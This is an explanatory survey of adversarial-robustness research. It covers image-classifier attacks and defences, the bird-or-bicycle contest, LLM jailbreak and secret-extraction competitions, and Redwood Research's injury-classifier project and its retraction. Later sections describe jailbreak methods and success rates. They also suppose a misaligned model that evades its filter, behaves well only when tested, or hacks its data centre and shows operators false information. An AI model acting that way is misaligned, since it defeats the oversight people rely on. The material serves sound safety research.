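The designers could instead add pictures with lines to the training data, which might well stop the line attack. But an attacker could then try another change, such as inverting the colours. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on some kinds of changes and testing it on others left out of training. This can't find the worst case, but it gives some idea of how the model would perform against an attacker who thinks of a new kind of change.

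### Refuted defences and hardness inversion

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences as weaker than first reported, drawing on three papers that re-tested other people's work. One of these, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), circumvented seven of the nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs on which the model fails. The usual attack then finds nothing and the defence scores well, even though a different search method could find those inputs.

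Hardness inversion, where a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker, can reveal mistakes in an evaluation. For example, suppose an attacker who needs a cat labelled as a dog succeeds on 30% of cat pictures. An attacker who will accept any wrong label must be able to succeed on at least those pictures, since "dog" is a wrong label. If a paper reports only 20% for the second attacker, the search for attacks missed at least a third of the pictures on which one was possible. Similarly, an attacker who knows a model's weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, because they can ignore the weights and copy the other's method.

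In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes an extreme case. A published defence was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100% when Carlini ran the attack that came with its code. The attack was pushing the model towards right answers instead of mistakes, so Carlini suggested running it in the opposite direction. Most errors are less obvious, and a paper without any hardness inversion may still have missed many attacks.

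These refutations aren't a good reason to prefer unrestricted attackers, whose attacks are even harder to search for. A better complaint about the norm ball is that researchers are spending a lot of compute to improve a score that doesn't correspond to a real threat. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, current trends suggest that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount of compute.

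### Learning to ignore changes that matter

A model that answers "3" to every picture is perfectly robust, since no change to a picture can alter its answer, but it is useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce a problem with norm-ball training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training picture. That is right only if the correct answer also stays the same. In one of the group's examples, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into a "5", and models with too much of this training still answered "3".

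*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) explains why choosing a better $\epsilon$ doesn't solve the problem. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that would make people give picture $x$ a different label. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\epsilon^*(x)$, changes larger than $\epsilon$ may still fool the model even though people would keep the same label. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, training penalizes the model for correctly labeling a "3" that has been changed into a "5" as a "5".

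A better measure of distance could avoid this trade-off, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the original task. The measure would have to place each picture of a "3" closer to every other "3" than to any other digit. Anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so they would no longer need the model.

Their most striking test involved a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of MNIST test images, its designers had proved that the model would keep giving the original label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues used a program to make 100 altered images within this limit, each designed to look like a different digit, and asked people to label them. The model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers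 then altered another 50 images by hand, and on these the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but keeping the original label is a mistake when the altered image looks like a different digit.

The evidence that defended models are worse than ordinary ones is a little less consistent. On images with a few heavily changed pixels, Jacobsen and colleagues found that an undefended model agreed with people 54% of the time, slightly less often than two of the five defended models did. In the 2020 paper, the defended models had the same scores, but the undefended model agreed 80% of the time. The comparison therefore depends a lot on which undefended model the researchers use. Tramèr and colleagues ran a better test by training a series of models against larger and larger changes. The models agreed with people less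 as the limit on the size of the changes rose, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model.

It's unclear how much this matters for photographs. A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences with a limit of 32/255 already ignore changes that matter. The estimate that people would reject about 10% of the inherited labels at the usual limit comes from only three viewers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also mentions preliminary evidence that attacks used during training can create images whose labels people would reject, in which case the model would be learning from some wrong labels.

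### Any mistake will do

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any model with any errors is vulnerable. Suppose that a company's model is right 99% of the time, and that an attacker has a model that is right 99.9% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The attacker runs both on a large collection of inputs and keeps the ones on which they disagree. The company's model alone is wrong on $0.01 \times 0.999$ of the inputs, or about 1%. The attacker's model alone is wrong on $0.001 \times 0.99$, or about 0.1%. The share of disagreements that expose the company's model is therefore

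$$\frac{0.00999}{0.00999+0.00099}\approx\frac{10}{11}$$

The attacker could find mistakes just as often with an ordinary test set attack, about one in every 100 inputs, but would have to know the right answers instead of getting them from the second model.

Real models often make the same mistakes, but this doesn't weaken the argument much. If the attacker's model fails only on inputs where the company's model gives the same wrong answer, the two disagree on 0.9% of inputs, and the company's model is wrong on all of them. The bigger weakness is that the attacker needs a better model than the company has, although a patient person can often take the place of that model.

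A capable attacker may be able to exploit even a tiny error rate. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model performed the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the model misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random points.

If this is right, solving adversarial examples means getting every answer right on every problem, which John_Maxwell compares to solving artificial general intelligence. That would make it a strange problem to start with. A commenter objected that the argument counts too many errors as adversarial examples. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats has made an error, but the commenter wouldn't call those pictures adversarial examples because they are nowhere near any likely starting image. John_Maxwell replied that they count if an attacker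 can find them and use them on purpose. This seems right for security, since an attacker who wants the detector to report a cat doesn't care whether the picture is close to a likely starting image.

Goodfellow gives a better answer, arguing that attackers need mistakes they can find and repeat. A defender can make both finding and repeating them difficult without a perfect model. Goodfellow gives the example of a guarded building with face recognition. Someone who keeps coming back in different glasses will probably get arrested, so a low error rate deters attackers. But someone trying to get a fake political picture past a detector can upload hundreds from anonymous accounts, and needs only one to get through.

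Goodfellow's simplest defence is a model that stores every input and gives no answer if the same one is sent again. In the earlier example, this would reduce the attacker's success rate from 99.5% to at most 2%, even though the model would make as many mistakes on new inputs as before. Goodfellow doesn't recommend it for real use, because attackers could slightly alter the input each time, or collect thousands of different mistakes in advance if they had their own copy of the model. Honest users might also send the same input twice. But Goodfellow thinks that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", and that a secure model will have to keep changing while people use it, probably alongside measures such as a limit on queries. A query limit also restricts the attacker, but a company can enforce it, unlike the norm ball.

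## The case for freeing the attacker and simplifying the task

If real attackers can send anything, researchers could let test attackers do the same and give the model an easier job instead. Olsson, Carlini and Goodfellow were among those who planned a contest like this in 2018. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explains that the organizers wanted to make it "as easy as possible for the defenders" while letting attackers submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Attackers could photograph real birds, render them with 3D software, paste pictures together or generate new ones.

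### The bird-or-bicycle contest

The model may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and one confident mistake on a clear picture defeats it. At least three people check each submitted picture, and it counts only if they all agree on what it shows. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can do it reliably with any picture, and models already did it perfectly on ordinary test pictures. The task still requires machine learning, unlike reversing a string of text, which takes only a few lines of ordinary code.

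The rules give attackers the model's weights and all of its code, because the goal is a model that makes no confident mistakes, rather than one that hides them. Attackers can search for as long as they like on their own computers, although each team may submit only ten pictures a day. The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week, and any new defence would have to withstand all the earlier attacks. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days while a bounty was offered for breaking it, and the other half would go to attackers.

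The attacker isn't completely free, though. The bird or bicycle has to look real, fill at least half of the picture and be fully visible. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could cover part of it or turn it into a drawing, but the contest excludes both tricks. The organisers needed these rules so that people could agree on the right answer. Researchers adopted the norm ball for much the same reason, but the contest gives attackers far more options.

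Later image research often uses "unrestricted" in a narrower sense. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered picture that keeps its original label, fools the model and doesn't look altered to people. The change can be any size, but the attacker works under a rule fairly close to the strictest of the five that Gilmer and colleagues set out. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks with 346 participants, and none produced pictures that passed as unmodified. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a picture can look altered as long as it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle.

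### Why the model may abstain

John_Maxwell argues that a model facing arbitrary inputs has to get every answer right, which seems hopeless. Abstention makes the goal conceivable, because the model can decline to label a strange picture as long as it detects its own uncertainty.

Suppose a machine is safe to run within some range of temperatures, and a model has to learn the range from examples. The machine was safe at 30 and 70 degrees and unsafe at 10 and 90. The model can answer "safe" from 30 to 70, answer "unsafe" at 10 or below and at 90 or above, and abstain everywhere else. If the safe temperatures form a single range, no attacker can find a temperature at which this model makes a mistake. A model that always had to answer would have to guess at 20 degrees, and an attacker could look for wrong guesses.

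Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a more general result. Their method learns from ordinary examples and then faces test inputs that an attacker may choose freely. It makes few mistakes on those inputs and rarely abstains on ordinary ones. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, both rates are at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs, and $d$ measures how complex the possible rules are. With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, the bound is about 1%.

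The method needs the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it can reject any of them. Otherwise an attacker could find one mistake and send it thousands of times. One copy may look normal, but thousands of similar inputs in a region with no training examples look suspicious. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, however, the defender publishes a fixed model before the attackers start, and a single mistake is enough to lose. The proof shows that abstention can help against an unrestricted attacker, but it doesn't show that anyone could win the contest.

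The rules let a defence abstain on every adversarial picture, provided that it answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures and gets those answers right. Defenders might cheat by submitting many models to work out which pictures are in the private set, so the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests. An obvious objection is that defenders would just build a model that abstains on anything unusual, but a model that could do this without cheating, even when attackers tried to disguise what was unusual, would be a great success. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that knows it may have misheard a name and asks its owner before it sends a private message to the wrong person, though abstaining is less useful to a self-driving car in the middle of a junction.

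Recognising unusual inputs is also difficult. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers attackers who must stay within some distance of a starting picture, and proves that letting a model abstain on unusual inputs helps little against them. If a model that can abstain withstands all changes up to size $\epsilon$, one can use it to build a model that never abstains and withstands all changes up to size $\epsilon/2$.

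Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a bird by at most $\epsilon/2$. The new model searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked picture for one on which the old model gives an answer, and copies that answer. It will find at least one, because the original picture is within range. Any picture it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so the old model can't have mislabelled it.

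This search would take far too long to be practical. But Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so people should be suspicious of a detector whose results imply an extraordinarily good classifier. Of 14 published detectors, the reported results for 12 implied a classifier far better than the best one known. Researchers re-tested many such detectors and broke them completely.

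If a model deserved to win the bird-or-bicycle contest, the same construction would turn it into a very slow classifier that never abstains. This classifier would get at least 80% of ordinary pictures right under attack, provided the attacker changed each picture by no more than half of a distance that leaves the object obvious. That is hard to achieve, so allowing models to abstain doesn't make the contest easy. But the theorem applies only to attacks that start from an existing picture, so it doesn't cover an attacker who photographs a bird from a strange angle. Abstaining probably helps most against attacks like that.

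### The warm-up

The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, all of them restricted. One attack looked for small changes by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs, one tried many rotations and shifts, and one looked for small changes using only the model's final answers. Google supplied two ordinary networks as baselines. Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li entered a model in January 2019, and Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered another that December. The scores are the share of right answers when each model answers on 80% of the pictures:

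| Entry | Unaltered pictures | Rotations and shifts | Small changes, estimated gradient | Small changes, final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both strong entries used methods from research on small changes. Zhang and Li adapted the training method of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) to cover rotations and shifts as well. Qin and Uesato's entry used the method of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which trains a model so that its loss changes nearly linearly around each training picture. The gradient then predicts fairly well how much a small change will raise the loss, so training needs fewer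 steps to find bad inputs. These results could give some encouragement to supporters of restricted attackers, though the attacks in the warm-up were restricted too.

A perfect score on fixed attacks is also weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues built a deliberately worthless defence that added random noise to each picture and reported every answer with complete certainty. It stopped both small-change attacks by interfering with their searches, but didn't improve the underlying model. It failed against the rotation attack, which just tries many rotations. Qin and Uesato's method was a serious defence, but only adaptive attacks would have shown how good it was.

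The full contest was supposed to provide those attacks. After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers announced that they were checking it and preparing to launch the contest. There's no sign that it ever launched. The announcement is still up, and Brown and colleagues' code was last changed in September 2020.

No defence ever faced the task under the full rules, so nobody knows whether the perfect entry would have survived even a day of free attacks, and the contest's disappearance isn't evidence that the task was too hard. The contest may have disappeared because of its cost. The organisers would have needed prize money, people to label pictures every week and a board to settle appeals, while anyone can run a norm-ball test on their own computer. If cost was the reason, that is a practical argument for restricted attackers.

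### Simple jobs for language models

A contest with free inputs on both sides did run in 2024, for language models. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how some teams tried to make GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 keep a secret while others tried to extract it. A model that refused everything would keep the secret, so each defence first had to pass a usefulness test, and 44 of the 72 submissions did. Attackers then held 137,063 chats with these defences, got the secret in 4% of them, and broke every defence at least once. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules all 44 would have lost, but this contest ranked defences by how few attackers broke them.

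A guess at the secret is either right or wrong, so nobody had to judge the answers. Being able to send several messages also seems to have helped attackers. They succeeded in about 11% of chats in which they sent four to seven messages and about 3% of chats in which they sent one. Some of this gap may come from attackers continuing the chats that were going well, but a test that allowed only one message would have missed many of the successes.

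*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses an even simpler task, which is never to write the word "purple". The best training method stopped three small language models from using the word when they answered ordinary questions. When the researchers searched for text to add to the questions that would make the models write it, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 100% against new additions of the same kind, but the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7% when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained models. Defences that changed or screened the prompt also failed.

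However, a simple program that checks each output for "purple" solves the problem completely. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid tasks like this, which ordinary code can solve. The result is still useful because it separates two ways a safeguard can fail. A developer may define harm badly, or may define it well but fail to enforce the definition. Filtering the output enforces the definition, but no list of forbidden words can cover dangerous advice.

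### One narrow harm

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop language models from helping anyone make a bomb, without making the models worse at anything else. A word filter can't do this. They compare the project to the bird-or-bicycle contest and to Redwood Research's earlier attempt to build a classifier that never misses an injury in a story. They started with one harm because an easier version of a problem can teach researchers about the harder one. Supporters of the norm ball make the same argument for studying small changes, but Wang, Hughes and colleagues let attackers type whatever they liked.

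An answer counted as a failure only if it was accurate, added something not already in the prompt, went well beyond Wikipedia and gave enough detail to build a lethal device. People judged the answers, because a defender could use any automatic judge as a filter and guarantee a perfect score. Attackers knew the prompts that guided the model and its classifiers, and could see their output probabilities when the company made these available, but didn't have the weights. The formal version of the problem also limits an attack to $2,000 worth of queries.

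Wang and colleagues first tried 321 previously published jailbreaks, which sometimes worked on GPT-3.5 but all failed against the newer models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A prompt the researchers wrote by hand and adjusted for each model succeeded in at least two of ten attempts on every model with standard safety training. Adversarial training on 3,725 attacks made GPT-3.5 much better at refusing the published jailbreaks and automatic variations on them, but the handwritten prompt still worked between 10% and 60% of the time on the three retrained versions. As with "purple", training helped most against attacks similar to those in the training data.

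They then tested five existing safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. A classifier can catch more jailbreaks by blocking more, so the researchers counted it as broken if catching every successful jailbreak would mean blocking over 5% of harmless requests. Each classifier broke under at least one kind of attack. The one that did best against most attacks failed completely against another. The researchers took this as a sign that a more capable model can bring new weaknesses.

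Wang and colleagues' own classifier read the whole exchange and worked through a checklist before deciding. It missed only one of the 321 published jailbreaks. When they invited the public to try to break it, people made over 3,000 attempts and found six that worked, which the researchers used to improve the classifier. This is very good by the usual standard of average success rates, but the one published jailbreak that got through did so consistently, so an attacker who knew about it could use it repeatedly. The researchers counted their defence as broken and concluded that even this narrow problem remained unsolved.

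That seems right for the models and classifiers of 2024. Narrowing the task still had some value, since six successes in over 3,000 attempts is a big obstacle for someone who has to find a jailbreak alone. Some AI companies have since kept the focus on a few narrow harms but relaxed the definition of defeat, paying bounties for universal jailbreaks instead of for any single failure. Other models remain easy to break. In May 2026, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked without changes.

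## The injury classifier, trained against unrestricted attackers

The injury classifier that Wang, Hughes and colleagues mention came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab that started in 2021. Its researchers wanted to use adversarial training to build a system that never made one kind of mistake, whatever text anyone gave it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that the training roughly doubled the time people needed to break the classifier. The researchers had hoped for much more, and later said their first announcement had been too positive.

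### Injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe

The system read three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured. Injuries to people and animals counted if they were at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and so did illness and death. The new sentence also couldn't reveal that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed.

Ziegler and colleagues called their choice of injuries arbitrary. They wanted a stand-in for the catastrophic actions that a powerful AI system might take, when even one failure could be too many. Injuries were convenient because people without special training can recognise them in a story, and even small language models can do the task fairly well.

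The researchers also wanted a kind of failure that no simple program can detect. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained why in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Researchers with an automatic checker might run it as often as they liked and come to rely on methods that wouldn't work when a person has to do each check. A company could perhaps pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release.

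Ziegler also wanted much higher reliability than researchers usually aim for. A model that withstands half of all attacks might do respectably on an image benchmark, but Redwood wanted to get as close to 100% as possible, reaching 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on.

### A very suspicious filter

The stories came from GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on fan fiction. They trained a second model, with 304 million parameters, to score how likely each new sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and generated another, giving up after 100 attempts.

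The first version of this classifier was trained on 166,210 snippets, each with a three-sentence prompt and a one-sentence completion. Only about 2.4% of GPT-Neo's ordinary completions contained an injury, so the researchers searched for text likely to contain one. For example, they selected text that had the word "sliced" and a weapon such as a sword, but no food such as bread. This raised the share of injuries in the training data to about 10%.

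Redwood set the threshold at about 0.2%, rather than a more obvious 50%, so the system rejected a sentence even if the classifier put the chance of an injury at one in 400. It also rejected about 25% of harmless completions. This lowered the quality of the stories only slightly, because GPT-Neo could always generate another completion. When people compared the final system's sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

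Such a strict filter might harm performance much more on other tasks. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a story can continue in many acceptable ways, while winning at the board game Go requires choosing from a much narrower set of moves. Ziegler agreed that one probably couldn't be as cautious on a task like that.

The threshold accounted for most of the reduction in injuries. Before any adversarial training, filtering had already reduced the estimated rate from 2.4% to 0.003%, a factor of about 800.

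### Three rounds of attack

The researchers then hired contractors to fool the classifier. In the first round, contractors wrote prompts and completions from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They had to get the score below 5% while still describing an injury. This limit was looser than the final threshold, so examples were easier to collect but may have been less like the failures that mattered.

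People write slowly, so the next round used GPT-3, a much larger language model, to paraphrase the contractors' snippets. In the last round, contractors rewrote snippets that contained an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| Source of the training snippets | Number | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
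| Ordinary fan fiction | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors writing from scratch | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors rewriting with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Other people labelled every snippet and often decided that an attempted attack contained no clear injury. The researchers kept these snippets as training data too. To test the value of each round, they trained a series of classifiers, removing one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. This kept the amount of data constant, so any improvement came from having different data.

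Because no norm ball limited how far attackers could change a snippet, the researchers couldn't assume that the altered version kept the original's label. They also had no program that could reliably check whether anyone still got hurt, since such a program would have been a better classifier than the one under attack.

The researchers tried to automate the attacks with several published methods, but Ziegler told AXRP that many weren't very good. They also trained a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. But the disagreement often came from one classifier wrongly flagging harmless text, and the snippets became repetitive. Ziegler had argued that such an attacker was unlikely to succeed if it had no more information than the classifier. Filan objected that people would label its snippets, which would give the classifier new information, and Ziegler conceded that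 the argument was a little overstated.

### Why attackers could write any completion

The classifier only had to filter GPT-Neo's writing, so Redwood could have limited contractors to sentences that GPT-Neo might plausibly produce. That would have been technically difficult, and it would have given contractors another confusing rule and slowed them down.

Ziegler and colleagues' main reason, though, was that a powerful, misaligned future model might deliberately try to get around its filter. The model could then start writing something different, so its past writing would be a poor guide to what the filter had to catch. The researchers therefore wanted to find every weakness in the classifier, including ones that GPT-Neo would never exploit.

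The contractors were close to fully unrestricted attackers. They had to keep to the four-sentence format and a length limit, and the researchers encouraged them to write coherent English, but they could describe any event in any words. This freedom made their examples very different from GPT-Neo's usual output, so training on them was unlikely to prevent many of the rare mistakes the classifier made on ordinary stories.

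### Twice as hard to break

The researchers measured how long contractors took, on average, to find one confirmed failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes, but the times in both rows roughly doubled. The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, and those that fooled it had usually fooled the earlier versions too. This suggests that training fixed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

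The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful snippets against each classifier, without knowing which classifier each one had fooled. The worst snippet against the first classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left. The worst against the final classifier showed a character in the afterlife with their father, which implied that the father had died. One person's ratings of so few snippets are weak evidence, but they support the same conclusion as the times.

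A doubling is still a small improvement for a project whose goal was to make failures impossible to find. Someone willing to spend 13 minutes on an attack will probably spend 26. It would take ten more doublings to raise the time to about 440 hours, and the later ones might be much harder.

The tool sped up attacks less than the researchers first thought. An early version of the paper said that it made attacks ten times as fast, based on an informal test in which one contractor found a single failure in 3.5 hours without the tool. When Ziegler and colleagues ran a larger comparison, the tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

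### Measuring failures that almost never happen

To test the classifiers on ordinary stories, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets and had people label each one at least twice. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries, and one of the versions in between missed three. On this evidence, adversarial training neither helped nor hurt on ordinary text.

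Even these few misses were mostly debatable. Between them, the classifiers missed four different snippets, and the researchers thought that only one clearly described an injury. The final classifier caught that one.

Two misses out of 2,447 injuries doesn't directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because the system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the classifier accepts a random completion of prompt $x$, and $m(x)$ the chance that a random completion contains an injury and the classifier accepts it anyway. The failure rate, averaged over prompts and ignoring the limit of 100 attempts, is

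$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{m(x)}{a(x)}\right]$$

Suppose that $m(x)$ is 0.1% for both a quiet conversation and a sword fight. If the classifier accepts 90% of completions for the conversation, the system fails on it about 0.11% of the time. If it accepts only 5% for the sword fight, the system draws about 20 completions before the classifier accepts one, and each is another chance for a mistake, so the system fails about 2% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to prompts on which the classifier rejected many completions.

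This gave an estimated failure rate of 0.003% for the original classifier and 0.0022% for the final one. The 95% confidence intervals were 0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.0056%, so the difference means very little. The researchers warned that they could easily have missed a few failures that would have counted heavily in the estimates, so even these intervals were probably too narrow.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, people have to label about 33,000 random outputs to find one failure. Redwood estimated that this would cost about $10,000, compared with about $8 for the 13 minutes a contractor needed with the tool. Most of the saving came from searching for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, since a contractor without the tool needed only 20 minutes.

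Comparing two classifiers costs far more. Suppose a new classifier fails half as often as the original. After 800,000 labels for each, one would expect about 24 failures from the original and 12 from the new one, barely enough to be reasonably confident that the difference isn't due to chance. At Redwood's prices, the 1.6 million labels would cost over $500,000.

Showing that failures are extremely rare also requires labeling many outputs, even if none of them fail. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. Being 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million outputs therefore requires labeling about three million random outputs and finding no failures.

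Random sampling estimates how often failures happen in normal use. A deliberate search takes much less work, but it measures how hard it is to find a failure. Redwood's contractors found failures in text that GPT-Neo might never have written, so the time they took to find them can't replace the missing labels.

Ziegler thought both measures mattered because a misaligned model could avoid detection in two ways, which the measures loosely match. It might behave well until something in its input showed that it was no longer in training, and a search for unusual inputs might reveal this. Or it might misbehave at random, but so rarely that nobody would notice during testing. A model that did this once in a million outputs would have about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 100,000 outputs without a failure.

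### The retraction

Redwood first announced the results in an upbeat blog post. In September 2022, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, gave a much less positive assessment. The researchers regretted that the tone of the announcement had given a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen well short.

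After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, used the rewriting tool to look for worse failures. In one snippet, a romantic garden scene ended with a man's eyes exploding and his instant death, followed by a strange list of boats and secret movements. The classifier scored the snippet at a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, so it would have passed the filter. Finding it took about 40 minutes.

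A commenter found that GPT-3 could spot this injury when asked to go through the text step by step, but not when asked for an immediate answer. Thomas replied that this was to be expected, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier, not GPT-3. Someone would have to attack the step-by-step method directly to learn whether it was more robust.

The researchers also found that their classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. They held some of the contractors' rewrites out of training, and the classifier gave more than 99% of these less than a 50% chance of containing an injury, even though most did contain one. dmz attributed this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

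This seems to conflict with the paper, which reports that each classifier missed very few attacks of the kinds it had trained on. The low threshold probably explains the difference. The filter rejected anything that scored above about 0.2%, so training could block an attack just by raising a snippet's score from, say, 0.1% to 1%, even if the classifier still rated the snippet as unlikely to contain an injury.

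### What the researchers thought went wrong

One problem was that most of the adversarial examples were borderline. In a typical one, a character says they tried something because someone else made it look easy the day before. The prompt makes clear that the "something" was slitting a throat, so the reader can infer an earlier death. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones. A mistake in the instructions to the labelling company had also removed the option to answer "unsure" in these tests, so many doubtful snippets were labelled "yes".

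dmz doesn't blame the contractors. Redwood had asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way was to make the injury vague. Paying them to find the most blatant injuries might have produced better training data. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they tried different tactics and found much more direct injuries. The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes may therefore say little about how hard it is to find a serious failure.

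The researchers also retrained the classifier too rarely, only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. If the researchers had retrained after every small batch, the classifier might have learned to resist each trick quickly, and contractors would have had to look for new ones.

Perhaps the most worrying suggestion is that the classifier learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Text rewritten word by word to lower its score may look odd for reasons unrelated to injuries. A classifier that gave odd-looking text slightly higher scores would do better on Redwood's tests without getting any better at recognising injuries. dmz suspects that this explains much of the measured improvement. It fits the finding about low scores, because with a threshold of 0.2%, a slightly higher score is enough to push a text over the threshold.

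More rounds of training might also have helped with this. Once the classifier rejected everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write text that looked ordinary, and the classifier could no longer have relied on style. But dmz expects the same problem with much more powerful systems. If attacks are too weak to fool a model, training may teach it to resist only those attacks.

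### Catastrophes that require competence

The researchers came to think they had also chosen the wrong task. Their classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a story. A larger model would probably have made fewer of these mistakes, but this would have taught them little about whether a capable model can be trusted.

dmz contrasts this with the catastrophes that worry Redwood most. An AI system might hack into the data centre where it runs and show its operators false information while it gains power. A model can't do this by accident, because it would have to carry out a long and difficult plan. A model that is capable enough to do it should also be able to avoid doing it, if training gives it the right incentives. The researchers saw this as one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

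To study failures of this kind, they suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training GPT-Neo itself, rather than a separate filter, to avoid writing them. A very weak model would almost never describe an injury vividly by chance. A model that produced such descriptions would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to stop.

On AXRP, Ziegler added that researchers should define a catastrophe narrowly but train the model to avoid a wider set of outputs. For example, they could train it to avoid any hint of harm but count only vivid injuries as failures. A model that made small mistakes near the edge of the wider set would then still be far from a catastrophe. Redwood had used one broad definition for both purposes, so every ambiguous sentence could count as a catastrophic failure.

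The change would make the task more like the problem of misaligned AI, but less like the problem of misuse. If a filter lets a dangerous answer through, the attacker benefits just as much whether or not the filter misunderstood the answer. Most safeguards against misuse have to work even when the model's mistakes come from misunderstanding, so Redwood's original task was fairly realistic for them.

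Deliberate failures might also be harder to find, even if they are easier to train away. A model that can carry out a complicated plan may also be able to behave well whenever someone is testing it.

### Too hard, or badly done?

Some critics thought Redwood's failure was predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers withstand barely visible changes, with limited success, and Redwood let attackers write whatever they liked. These critics thought the project was unlikely to succeed without a major new idea, and that Redwood might have saved time and money by talking to people who had already worked on adversarial robustness.

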